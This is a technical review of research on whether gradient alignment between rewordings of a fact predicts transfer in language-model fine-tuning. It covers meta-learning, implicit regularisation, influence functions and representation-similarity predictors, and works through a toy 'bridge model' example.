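Ordinary training already contains a slight push towards alignment, as Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, showed with a short calculation. Suppose a model takes a step on phrasing 1 and then a step on phrasing 2, both of size $\eta$. The first step moves the parameters by $-\eta g_1$. By the time of the second step, the gradient of phrasing 2 has therefore changed from $g_2$ to approximately $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the Hessian of its loss. Together the steps move the parameters by

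$$-\eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

The first term is what a single step on both phrasings at once would do. If the order of the phrasings is random, the other term averages to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,(H_2\, g_1 + H_1\, g_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, \nabla_\theta\,(g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

by the product rule. This is a small move in the direction that raises the inner product fastest.

The bridge model shows why this needn't improve transfer. The inner product of its two phrasings' gradients starts at 0.667. A joint step of size 0.1 lowers it to 0.535, and two successive steps lower it to 0.537. It is higher after successive steps only because the model has learned slightly less, which leaves larger residuals. The cosine similarity is 0.5 either way, since the bridge model's features can't change. In a deep network, where features can change, successive steps could also make the gradients point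 in more similar directions.

Nichol and colleagues studied meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. An earlier method, MAML, adjusts the starting parameters so that a training step on one batch of a task lowers the loss on another batch. To first order, the loss after that step is $L_2(\theta) - \eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, so minimising it directly favours a large inner product between the two batches' gradients. Their method, Reptile, takes several ordinary steps on one task and then moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result. With two steps, the inner product's weight relative to the loss is a quarter of what it is in MAML. If we treat each fact as a task and each phrasing as a batch, both methods should make phrasings of the same fact help each other.

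The approximation holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small. Nichol and colleagues tested the methods on image classification and measured accuracy, not gradients. In one test, a simplified version of MAML did worse when its last batch reused images from earlier batches. Similarly, training repeatedly on one phrasing of a fact may help a model generalise to new phrasings less than alternating between several.

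### Small batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended this kind of analysis to a full pass through the training data. Suppose the data form $m$ batches and the model trains on each batch once. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the parameters stay close to a smooth descent on a modified loss:

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \|g_k - \nabla L\|^2$$

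where $L$ is the average loss over all the data and $g_k$ is the gradient on batch $k$. The last term penalises disagreement between the batches. For small batches, its expected size is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, because a large batch averages out the differences between its examples. If one batch holds all the data, the term vanishes.

Nichol and colleagues found a push towards a larger inner product, while Smith and colleagues found a penalty on squared distance. The difference comes from what each compares successive steps with. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, compare them with the same number of steps on the combined data. For two batches, the average difference is

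$$-\tfrac{1}{8}\,\eta^2\, \nabla_\theta\, \|g_1 - g_2\|^2$$

A model can reduce this distance by shrinking both gradients without changing their directions. If it fits all its training data perfectly, every gradient is zero, and so is the penalty.

Smith and colleagues tested their result on an image classifier. Explicitly adding the penalty to the loss improved test accuracy at a low learning rate, and the best penalty strength equalled the best learning rate without the penalty, as the theory suggests. But they added both penalty terms together, so the improvement could have come from either shorter gradients or better agreement between them. The theory also assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches is small, which they call "an extreme approximation".

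Dandi and colleagues designed a method that penalises only the disagreement and works with large batches. They applied a version of it to data spread over many machines, which train separately and regularly average their parameters. When each of 47 machines had images of only one handwritten character, the method raised accuracy to 86.0%, from 82.9% with plain averaging. When the images were distributed at random, the gain was only 0.3 points. This fits the idea that alignment matters most when the sources of data differ, though recognising characters is very different from learning facts.

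### Batch size and the preference for reliable definitions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that this implicit penalty explains why their model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag. If so, the difference should shrink with larger batches. They trained Pythia-2.8B to convergence on the data from both stages at once, using batches of up to about 16,000 examples, essentially the whole dataset. The difference shrank as the batches grew and had practically disappeared at the largest size.

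However, accuracy also fell for every group of aliases. When a model answers few questions correctly about any alias, its accuracy can't differ much between one kind of definition and another. Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same amount of data. A pass through 16,000 examples takes about 60 updates at the researchers' usual batch size of 256, but only one at the largest size. Training to convergence should reduce this problem, but the fall in accuracy suggests that some of it remained.

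A repeat with Pythia-1B over five runs mostly showed the same trend, but the trend seemed to reverse at a batch size of 32, where the implicit penalty should be strong. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas these models were trained with Adafactor, which rescales the gradients. Rescaling changes the analysis, so *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) redoes it for Adam and a related optimiser, RMSProp.

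Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the implicit penalty is responsible. They didn't report gradient alignment at each batch size, which would have shown whether larger batches reduced alignment. Comparing the preference at checkpoints with equal overall accuracy would also have helped separate the preference from the general decline.

### Aligning gradients across languages

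Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Reptile*, measured both alignment and transfer. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT and treated each language as a task. Ordinary Reptile takes successive steps within one task, so it aligns gradients from batches in the same language. Sequential Reptile draws each step from a random language, so training also raises the inner products between gradients from different languages.

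| F1 score | Ordinary joint training | Reptile | Sequential Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, nine languages | 76.5 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Recognising names, twelve languages | 82.9 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| Trained on English questions, tested on six other languages | 54.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 |

Sequential Reptile also produced the highest cosine similarity between the tasks' gradients. But it kept the model closer to its pretrained weights, so the model lost less of its pretrained knowledge of other languages, and this alone could have improved transfer. A rival method that penalises distance from the pretrained weights did worse than Sequential Reptile, but it failed to prevent the forgetting, so the comparison can't rule out reduced forgetting as the cause of the better transfer.

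The last row of the table makes this alternative more plausible. In that experiment, the "tasks" were four groups of English examples, sorted by similarity. The method never compared an English gradient with one from another language, yet accuracy in the other languages rose.

Lee and colleagues also varied the step size within each sequence, which controls how strongly the method aligns gradients. Cosine similarity changed as they expected, but the best test score came at an intermediate setting. So more alignment didn't always mean more transfer, although the step size also affects other aspects of learning. These tasks measure skills such as finding an answer in a given passage, whereas a model that learns who designed the Kestrel Bridge has to store the fact.

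### One gradient step in place of a prompt

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas trained a model for almost exactly the ability in question. They asked whether a model could learn to respond to one gradient step on a text as if the text were in its prompt, where even reversed questions are usually easy. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid \text{text, query})\ \Big\|\ P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \text{query})\Big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{LM}}(\theta), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\text{text};\theta)$$

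The first distribution comes from the original model with the text in its prompt. The second comes from the model being trained, after one gradient step on the text, with only the query in its prompt. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and the last term preserves general language ability. As in MAML, training adjusts the parameters from which the step begins. Using the correct answer in place of the original model's prediction gives nearly identical results.

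They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, with a step size of 0.001. Before the meta-training, they briefly fine-tuned it on some of each dataset to teach it the format. This is a sensible precaution because early gradients can be almost entirely about format. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to judge whether one sentence follows from another by answering "True" or "False". They compared its gradients on this data with its gradients on the same inputs with shuffled answers, from which the model can learn only the format. The cosine similarity between the two was close to 1 at the start and about 0.2 after 400 steps. When they first trained a removable prompt to capture the format, fine-tuning the model transferred better to tasks in other formats.

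Zhang and colleagues tested paraphrases and reversals on invented facts, with 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples for each task. In the paraphrase task, the model took a step on a sentence such as "The first person to walk on Mars is Evan Armstrong" and then had to complete "The history books record that the first person on Mars is". After meta-training, its accuracy was very high. In the reversal task, where the training sentence began with the name, accuracy was lower but still well above that of the same model without meta-training.

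The other two tasks were SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and WikiText, which asks for the continuation of a text. These are the accuracies for the version trained on correct answers:

| | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |
| One step, no meta-training | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| One step, after meta-training | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| One step on a low-rank adapter, no meta-training | 45.1% | 32.2% |
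| One step on a low-rank adapter, after meta-training | 72.0% | 38.3% |

On SQuAD, meta-training all the parameters closed about 28% of the gap between an ordinary step and the prompt. Restricting both the meta-training and the step to a low-rank (LoRA) adapter closed about 60% of it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the restriction prevents overfitting when data are limited.

The model used the content of the passage. After a step on an unrelated passage, its accuracy on SQuAD was 29.7%, below the original model's 35.2% without any passage. But the ability was quite specific to its training. A model meta-trained on WikiText and then fine-tuned on SQuAD's format scored 47.8% after a step on a SQuAD passage, barely better than without meta-training.

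The model meta-trained on single passages also had trouble learning several passages together. After learning 16 passages, it scored 39.6%, compared with 42.6% for the model without meta-training. Meta-training on groups of 16 raised the score to 46.6%.

This weakness matters for the invented facts, because the model learned and answered questions about one fact at a time. A step on "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars" makes the name more likely, since the loss includes the name's tokens. Meta-training could therefore have taught the model to answer with whichever name it had just learned, without connecting that name to Mars. The same shortcut would work for paraphrases. One could test for it by asking about a different person's description after the step, or by teaching the model about several people at once.

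### Lower loss after a step is not the same as alignment

Meta-training for correct answers minimises the target's loss after an actual step on the source. A larger inner product can lower this loss, but so can getting better at answering before the step. For example, the meta-trained model correctly answered that the Rhine separates Austria from Switzerland without a step on the passage, whereas the original model had answered "Germany". When asked where in Scotland the V&A museum planned a gallery, the meta-trained model gave the right answer, Dundee, only after the step. The paraphrase and reversal tasks use invented names, which a model can hardly guess in advance, so they show more clearly whether the step itself helped.

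The objective also rewards curvature that makes the loss fall faster along the step. Even a larger inner product doesn't necessarily mean a higher cosine similarity. Suppose a step of size 0.001 must raise an answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The loss must then fall by 8.5, which would take an inner product of about 8,500 if the first-order estimate held. If the two gradients were equally long and had a cosine similarity of 0.5, each would need a length of about 130. Meta-training could make the gradients that long without changing the angle between them.

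Zhang and colleagues didn't report gradient alignment before or after meta-training, so we can't tell from their results which of these changes occurred. The results do show that training can make a step on one phrasing help much more with another, and that ordinary fine-tuning's failure to reverse facts isn't a fixed limit of gradient descent.

*Retrievable Gradients* (2026) takes a similar approach to storing documents. Its method, REGRAD, computes a gradient for each document using ordinary next-token loss, which mostly rewards reproducing the text word for word. It therefore meta-trains the starting parameters so that a step along this gradient also helps the model answer questions. It learns a separate step size $\alpha_\ell$ for each adapter matrix $\ell$ as well, so the first-order estimate becomes

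$$\Delta L_{\text{tgt}} \approx -\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\; g_{\text{tgt},\ell} \cdot g_{\text{src},\ell}$$

Another way to improve transfer without changing any gradient is to take larger steps in the matrices where the gradients of the document and the question already align.

To test whether alignment itself causes transfer, one could meta-train a model to raise the cosine similarity between the gradients of different phrasings of the same fact, while keeping the gradients' lengths and the loss before the step roughly constant. A control model would get the same training with mismatched pairs, such as the statement about Orla Venn and a question about Tomas Reck. Both models would then learn new facts through ordinary fine-tuning. If the first model correctly answered more reworded questions about those facts, and its advantage grew with the increase in cosine similarity, that would be good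 evidence of a causal effect.

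## When the score misleads, and how to check

Gradient alignment can usefully predict transfer without causing it. But a pair of phrasings can have a high score even when training on one doesn't improve the model's performance on the other, or improves it for reasons unrelated to the fact. An experimenter can detect most of these cases with a few extra measurements.

### High cosine similarity, no improvement

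If a model already predicts the source well, further training on it teaches the model almost nothing, however well the two gradients align. This is gradient saturation. In the bridge model, suppose that earlier training has raised the probability of "Kestrel" after "Orla Venn is the designer of the" to 0.99, purely through the weights for that wording. The weights for Orla Venn's name are still zero, so after "Orla Venn drew up the design of the" the model still gives Kestrel a probability of 1/3. The source's residual has shrunk to $(-0.01, 0.005, 0.005)$, and the inner product is now

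$$1 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.01 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.005 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.005\right) = 0.01$$

It was 0.667 before any training. The cosine similarity is still 0.5, because the residual has become shorter without changing direction.

More training on the source would eventually raise the paraphrase's probability, since half of each step goes to the weights for the name. But raising it from 0.33 to 0.61 would take about 3,000 steps of size 0.1. A model that starts with all weights at zero reaches 0.61 in 23 steps.

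Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, prove a general version. If the residuals of a group of examples go to zero and their Jacobians stay bounded, the group's gradient goes to zero too, and so does its component in every direction. For two phrasings, the same argument gives

$$|g_{\text{tgt}} \cdot g_{\text{src}}| \le B\,\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|\,\|r_{\text{src}}\|$$

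where $B$ is the bound on the source's Jacobian. They demonstrated the effect in small image classifiers by following one group of artificially exaggerated images. With a squared-error loss, the group's gradient stayed long. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, it kept its alignment with the direction they were tracking, but its squared component in that direction fell by orders of magnitude as the network became confident.

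The evidence from language models is less clear. Akyürek and colleagues suspected saturation when gradients from fine-tuning traced real facts worse than gradients from pre-training did. If saturation were the cause, fine-tuning gradients should do especially badly on facts the model had already learned in pre-training. But on those facts they did better than pre-training gradients, with a mean reciprocal rank of 64.2 compared with 54.5. The gradients were compared by cosine similarity, which small gradients alone don't lower, so something besides saturation was probably involved.

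Researchers can check for saturation by recording the length of both gradients and the probability of both answers next to each cosine similarity. A very short source gradient means the model has little left to learn from the source, and a very short target gradient means the model has little room to improve on the target. If many pairs are saturated, the experiment needs an earlier checkpoint or facts that the model can't already know.

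### Accurate for a few steps, then useless

An alignment score can correctly predict the next few steps but fail over the whole run. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, measured how quickly such predictions fail in BERT. They took a checkpoint from fine-tuning on film-review sentiment and repeatedly continued training from it, each time giving one of 32 training examples slightly less weight. All the runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random choices. At each step, they correlated influence scores from the starting checkpoint with the actual changes in loss on 16 test examples.

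The correlation was high for the first few steps, then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. In an image classifier, it was never as high and also declined.

This happens because runs that differ only slightly drift apart. The distance between their parameters grew exponentially with the learning rate summed over training steps, by a factor of $e$ for every increase of 0.008 to 0.03 in that sum. At a constant learning rate of 0.00002, the distance would double every 270 to 1,200 steps.

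All influence scores assume that a small change in the training data changes the final parameters roughly in proportion, and Schioppa and colleagues conclude that this drift breaks the assumption. They also correct a separate flaw in TracIn, which adds up the effects of individual steps as if an early step had no effect on later ones. Their correction implies that if the model trains on the source at step $s$ and finishes at step $T$, and the runs with and without that step stay close together, the effect on the target's final loss is approximately

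$$\Delta L_{\text{tgt}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_T)^\top \left(I - \eta H_{T-1}\right)\cdots\left(I - \eta H_{s+1}\right) g_{\text{src}}(\theta_s)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss at step $t$. An alignment score measured at step $s$ leaves out all the factors in brackets and uses the target's gradient from before the later training. Each factor shrinks the update in directions where the loss curves upwards and stretches it where the loss curves downwards. Suppose the step size times the curvature is 0.001 in one direction and −0.001 in another. After 1,000 steps, the first part of the update has shrunk to 0.37 of its size and the second has grown to 2.7 times its size, so the update may no longer point anywhere near its original direction.

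*Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) derives a less pessimistic bound on this drift and argues that the length of the gradient determines whether influence functions work.

The BERT experiment was also a hard test, because the effect to be detected came from a tiny change in the weight of one example among many. When a model trains on the source repeatedly, the effect is much larger, and each pass renews it. This may be why the advantage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliable tag persisted through ten passes. Even in BERT, the scores were useful over short runs. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions far more often by training for at most 50 further steps on relabelled influential examples than by training on relabelled random ones.

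Gradients also change direction early in fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues used gradients to choose 5% of a large dataset for training Llama-2-7B, then averaged the model's scores on three benchmarks:

| Gradients used to choose the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 46.0 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 46.2 |
| One checkpoint from a warm-up run | 47.8 |
| Four checkpoints from a warm-up run | 49.3 |

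Gradients from before fine-tuning were almost no better than chance, which is worrying for anyone who wants to forecast transfer from the pretrained model alone. Results for such gradients were more encouraging in the *LESSER* experiments, but those measured loss on the target task. Much of the early change during fine-tuning may concern the format of the data, which is another reason for a warm-up on other facts.

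The sum over steps also assigns two identical examples twice the benefit of one, a weakness that Xia and colleagues acknowledge. If a model trains on ten similar paraphrases of the Venn statement, adding up their scores will probably overstate what it learns.

To check the score, researchers can measure the target's loss throughout the run and see how its correlation with the starting score changes. It also helps to do a control run that leaves out the source but uses the same batches and random choices. As *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explains, when a model hasn't finished training, retraining it without one example also gives it more time to learn everything else. The control run includes that extra learning, so subtracting its result leaves the effect of the source.

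### The optimiser takes a different step

A score may work in a test with plain gradient descent but fail in the real fine-tuning run, because the optimiser moves the parameters in a different direction. Xia and colleagues tested their correction for Adam, using a warm-up run on all the data. Training on data chosen with the Adam formula gave an average score of 50.5, compared with 49.7 for plain gradients and 47.8 for the signs of the gradients.

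The difference of 0.8 points is small, since scores on a single benchmark typically varied by more than half a point between repeated runs. On questions in several languages, plain gradients scored slightly higher. Using gradient signs, which should approximate Adam early in training, did worse than making no correction.

Other results on whether such corrections help are mixed. Akyürek and colleagues rescaled gradients the way the optimiser does, which raised the mean reciprocal rank in fact tracing by 7.2 points for pre-training checkpoints but made no clear difference for fine-tuning ones. Schioppa and colleagues tried a similar rescaling for Adam in BERT, but found that it predicted changes in loss less well than plain gradients.

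The most direct check is to take one real optimiser step on the source, starting from the saved running averages, and compare the change in the target's loss with both estimates. If the corrected estimate is accurate for one step but the score fails over the run, the problem lies in the later steps. One can also repeat the run with plain gradient descent, but only as a diagnosis, because it trains language models less well. It averaged 44.0 on Xia and colleagues' benchmarks, compared with 46.9 for Adam.

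Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, causes a simpler error. If the limit is 1 and the source gradient has a length of 20, the clipped step has a twentieth of the effect predicted from the inner product. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so it doesn't affect the cosine similarity. In a batch, the amount of clipping also depends on the other examples.

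LoRA changes which directions are available. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a product of two small matrices, $c\,BA$, where $c$ is a constant. Usually $B$ starts at zero and $A$ is random. At the first step, only $B$ has a non-zero gradient, and for a single token position the inner product is

$$c^2\,(\delta_{\text{tgt}} \cdot \delta_{\text{src}})\,(A h_{\text{tgt}} \cdot A h_{\text{src}})$$

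Here $h$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ is the loss gradient at its output. For the full matrix, the second factor would be $h_{\text{tgt}} \cdot h_{\text{src}}$, but for the adapter it is the dot product of random projections of the two inputs. At rank 64, the projection gives the inputs' cosine similarity a typical error of about 0.12 if they are nearly perpendicular. Full gradients therefore predict an adapter's first step only roughly, and the match may get worse as $A$ and $B$ both change. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the adapter's own gradients after the warm-up run.

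### Same answer, different fact

Two texts can align because they share an answer or a sentence pattern, even when they state unrelated facts. To see this in the bridge model, add a fourth feature, which is 1 if the text names Tomas Reck, and suppose that he owns the Kestrel Bridge. "Tomas Reck is the owner of the…" shares the pattern "is the … of the" with the source, so the features are

$$x_{\text{Venn}} = (1,1,0,0), \qquad x_{\text{Reck}} = (0,1,0,1)$$

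In the untrained model, the overlap is 1, the inner product is 0.667 and the cosine similarity is 0.5, the same values as for the genuine paraphrase about Orla Venn. If Reck owned the Heron Bridge instead, the cosine similarity would be −0.25.

The score correctly predicts the change in loss, since a small step on the Venn sentence would lower the loss on the Reck sentence as much as on the paraphrase. But that improvement has nothing to do with what the model learned about Orla Venn. Comparing Kestrel with a wrong answer such as Heron wouldn't reveal the problem, because the step raises the probability of Kestrel relative to Heron for anyone named in that sentence pattern.

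Changing the person's name shows whether the alignment depends on it. When "Tomas Reck" replaces "Orla Venn" in "Orla Venn drew up the design of the Kestrel Bridge", the alignment with the source drops from 0.667 to zero, so it came from her name. If the sentence about the owner names a third person, its alignment stays at 0.667. This test is a useful addition to the usual comparison pairs, but it can't catch a denial of the fact, because a denial keeps both names.

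Shared names also affect real models. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", whose answer is the piano, the three training sentences that Akyürek and colleagues' gradient method ranked highest did not mention the composer. They were about a former pupil of Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road.

A single token can dominate the score. Akyürek and colleagues found that including the end-of-answer token lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 24.8 points for pre-training checkpoints. They explain that mT5 was pre-trained to fill in several blanks, so it gave a low probability to stopping after one. The resulting high loss on that token would have appeared in every example and added a similar component to every gradient. Including the token did no harm with fine-tuning checkpoints, where the model had learned to stop. Breaking the inner product down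 by token is a good way to find such cases.

### One direction for every input

Fine-tuning sometimes improves the answers to many different prompts by changing the model's internal state in nearly the same way for all of them. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma 3 12B, as they report in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They used LoRA to train the model on tasks that require a conclusion the training data never state. In one, it learned to choose risky options and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In others, it had to identify a city from its distances to other cities, or a function from its outputs.

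Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on one layer and recorded the vector it added to the layer's output for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. When they trained a steering vector directly, it did as well as the adapter or better on these tasks.

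A gradient step on one weight matrix shows how this can happen. After a step on a single token position of the source, the matrix's output for the target changes by

$$-\eta\,(h_{\text{src}} \cdot h_{\text{tgt}})\,\delta_{\text{src}}$$

The change always lies along $\delta_{\text{src}}$, and the target's input affects only its size and sign. If all the training examples require a similar change, the whole run will push the output along nearly one line.

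For a vector $v$ that the model adds to every input, the loss gradient is $\delta$, so $v$ contributes $\delta_{\text{tgt}} \cdot \delta_{\text{src}}$ to the inner product, which has no input term. Two texts with nothing in common will therefore align if the same change to $v$ would lower the loss on both, and training on either will then lower the loss on the other.

In the bridge model, a feature that is 1 for every text plays this role. It raises the inner product for the genuine paraphrase from 0.667 to 1.333. It also gives any other text whose answer is Kestrel an inner product of at least 0.667, even if the text shares no other feature with the source. Subtracting the inner product for a Kestrel text with no other shared feature from the paraphrase's leaves the part that comes from Orla Venn's name.

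How much this matters for facts depends on the training data. If a model trains only on the Venn statement, it could lower its loss by making "Kestrel Bridge" more likely in every context. It can't learn a thousand facts with different answers with one constant vector, though it might still learn to favour the names of bridges.

Wang and colleagues' results have similar limits. In the city and function tasks, they added the trained steering vector only at the tokens of the code name. A vector that acts only on the name "Orla Venn" could represent real knowledge about her. In a fourth task, the model had to behave differently when a trigger was present and then report that it had such a trigger. Neither adapters nor steering vectors led it to report the trigger correctly, so the task can't show whether a constant vector is enough.

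To test whether fine-tuning shifts hidden states in the same direction regardless of the input, one can compare what it adds to the hidden states of the target and of an unrelated passage. If the two additions are nearly parallel, one can replace the adapter with their average and test the target again. If the improvement remains, it didn't depend on the model recognising the fact. A simpler check, which needs no access to hidden states, is to see whether the model now answers "Kestrel Bridge" to unrelated questions.

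### Do influence functions work on large language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, conclude that they mostly don't. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on data that fell into known categories, then checked whether the training example with the highest score for a test example came from the same category. They compared influence functions with the plain inner product of gradients and with the similarity of hidden states. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, where DataInf is one of the influence-function methods:

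| Category to match | Gradient inner product | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, half of the data | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, 8% of the data | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion in a sentence (5 kinds) | 26.7% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformation (10 kinds) | 14.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problem (10 kinds) | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Hidden trigger phrase (5 phrases) | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

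The 0.1% is the most informative figure, because choosing at random would be right about 8% of the time. A score that merely ignored the content would not do so much worse than chance, so something must have systematically favoured the harmless examples. Gradient length is a likely cause, since Li and colleagues used inner products of unnormalised gradients. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, giving all gradients the same length raised the mean reciprocal rank by 32.9 points for pre-training checkpoints. Li and colleagues don't report the cosine similarity, which would have shown whether length was the problem here.

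A method can also match categories without finding the examples that most affect the answer. The retraining test is stronger evidence on this point. Models trained on examples chosen by hidden states did better on emotions and sentence transformations than models trained on examples chosen by influence functions, and about equally well on arithmetic.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first concerns the Hessian, which has few large values relative to the model's number of parameters. To invert it, researchers add a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which makes the inverse close to the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$. An influence function would then reduce to the plain inner product. This fits the finding that LiSSA, one of the Hessian-based methods, gave almost the same results as the inner product in most tests. But the approximation fails in the few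 directions where the Hessian is large, and the gradients may lie mostly in those directions. Grosse and colleagues report that their own approximation is competitive with much slower iterative methods, but this result concerns how well it computes the influence function, not how well the influence function predicts a model's behaviour.

Their next reason is that influence functions assume the model has finished training, and in their tests the accuracy of the scores was unstable during training. Finally, they argue that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved Llama's parameters by a distance of 0.13 and left its rate of answering harmful requests below 1%. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved them just as far and raised the rate to 91%. This counts against measuring influence by distance, but gradient alignment depends on direction. We would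 expect two equally long steps to have very different effects if only one of them aligned with the gradient of the harmful answers.

A score can predict the loss well but fail to predict the model's answers. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, closeness in gradients tracked the loss on the target task in every model they tried, but its link with task performance was weaker in newer models. When they chose from a different pool of training data, hidden states and text embeddings matched or beat gradients on task performance. Xia and colleagues warn that a lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy, particularly when the model writes long answers. The mismatch between loss and accuracy should be smaller for a fact with a short answer, and an experimenter can measure it by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of the most likely wrong one.

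## Other predictors of transfer

Gradients take a lot of computation and storage, whereas hidden states need only a forward pass and word overlap doesn't need the model. Several measures that take less computation than gradients strongly predict related kinds of generalisation. However, no published study appears to compare gradient alignment with hidden states or word overlap on the same pairs of reworded facts.

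### Similar representations across languages

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained transformers with about 2 million parameters from scratch on invented facts about births and deaths. The texts were in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence templates made of random words. The languages shared only the names, cities and years. The texts therefore resemble English and French versions of the Venn statement, in which the bridge is "Kestrel" in both languages.

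Depending on the run, between 0% and 30% of the events appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one. The models were then tested on the one-language facts in the other language. Good transfer between paraphrases didn't guarantee transfer between languages. Most models handled new wordings in the original language almost perfectly, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

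To predict accuracy in the other language, they computed a "unification score":

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\text{facts}}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training examples of one fact in the two languages, and sim is the average cosine similarity of their representations, which are either the hidden states just before the answer or the parameter gradients at the answer. A score of 1 means the model represents a fact as similarly across languages as within one language.

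Across training runs, the score's correlation with accuracy in the other language was 0.97 for hidden states and 0.94 for gradients, so gradients had no advantage here. This result is less circular than the link between hidden-state consistency and recall under mixed training, because the score was computed from facts in both languages and accuracy was measured on facts in only one.

But each point in these correlations is a whole training run, so they support only group-level prediction. The proportion of facts in both languages also correlated strongly with accuracy, and an experimenter knows that proportion before training. Comparing runs with the same proportion would show how much the score adds. Blum and colleagues also don't say which checkpoint they used to compute the scores. If they used the last one, they measured the scores at the same time as transfer, so the correlations don't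 show that the score can forecast it.

The score was still useful for choosing between models. The researchers repeatedly drew a third of the 110 runs and picked the run with the highest score. This worked about as well as picking by accuracy on a small test set in the other language, and much better than picking by accuracy in the original language. The correlation was much weaker when they instead measured how easily a linear probe could tell the two languages apart.

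Changing how often each city appeared in each language also changed transfer, even when no facts were added in both languages. When some cities appeared mostly in one language, the language was a clue to the answer, and transfer was worse. When each answer was equally common in both languages, the models' hidden states separated less by language and transfer improved. This shows that the training data affect both transfer and the similarity of hidden states across languages, but not that similarity causes transfer.

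For individual facts, the prediction was much weaker. Blum and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on facts that had a Wikipedia article in only one of twelve languages, and used the hidden-state score to predict which facts the model could also answer in another language. The ROC score was about 0.65, meaning that given one fact that transferred and one that didn't, the hidden-state score would rank them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not report a gradient score for this test.

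### Linear readability before fine-tuning

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) found a strong predictor, measured before any fine-tuning. The predictor concerns new facts, not rewordings of a fact the model has just learned.

In one study, researchers started from relations that a model had already learned, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on sentences that paired some places with their labels, without mentioning continents, then tested it on other places. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, although no training example gave Munich's label.

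A relation's "pre-linearity" measures how easily a linear probe can read the original answer from the pretrained model's hidden state at the subject, such as "Paris". The probe uses only the 16 directions in which these states vary most. Pre-linearity is the probe's accuracy on subjects it was not trained on, minus a baseline close to chance.

In tests of 70 relations in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the correlation between pre-linearity and accuracy on the held-out subjects was 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. It remained 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling jointly for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects occur in pre-training text, and how well the model recalled the original relation. Recall alone was a weaker predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74.

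These correlations compare relations, but the errors give some evidence about individual subjects. For each error, such as a fine-tuned model giving Munich the label for Asia, Mehri and Schütze checked whether the wrong answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for that subject. It was for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. For the pretrained model's own top three, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

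Gradients may explain this. For a weight matrix that takes the subject's hidden state as input, a gradient step on Paris changes the output for Munich in proportion to the inner product of the two states. If European places have similar states and Asian places have different ones, a label learned for Paris will spread to other European places rather than Asian ones. Gradient alignment between Paris and Munich might then predict the same results, but Mehri and Schütze did not measure it.

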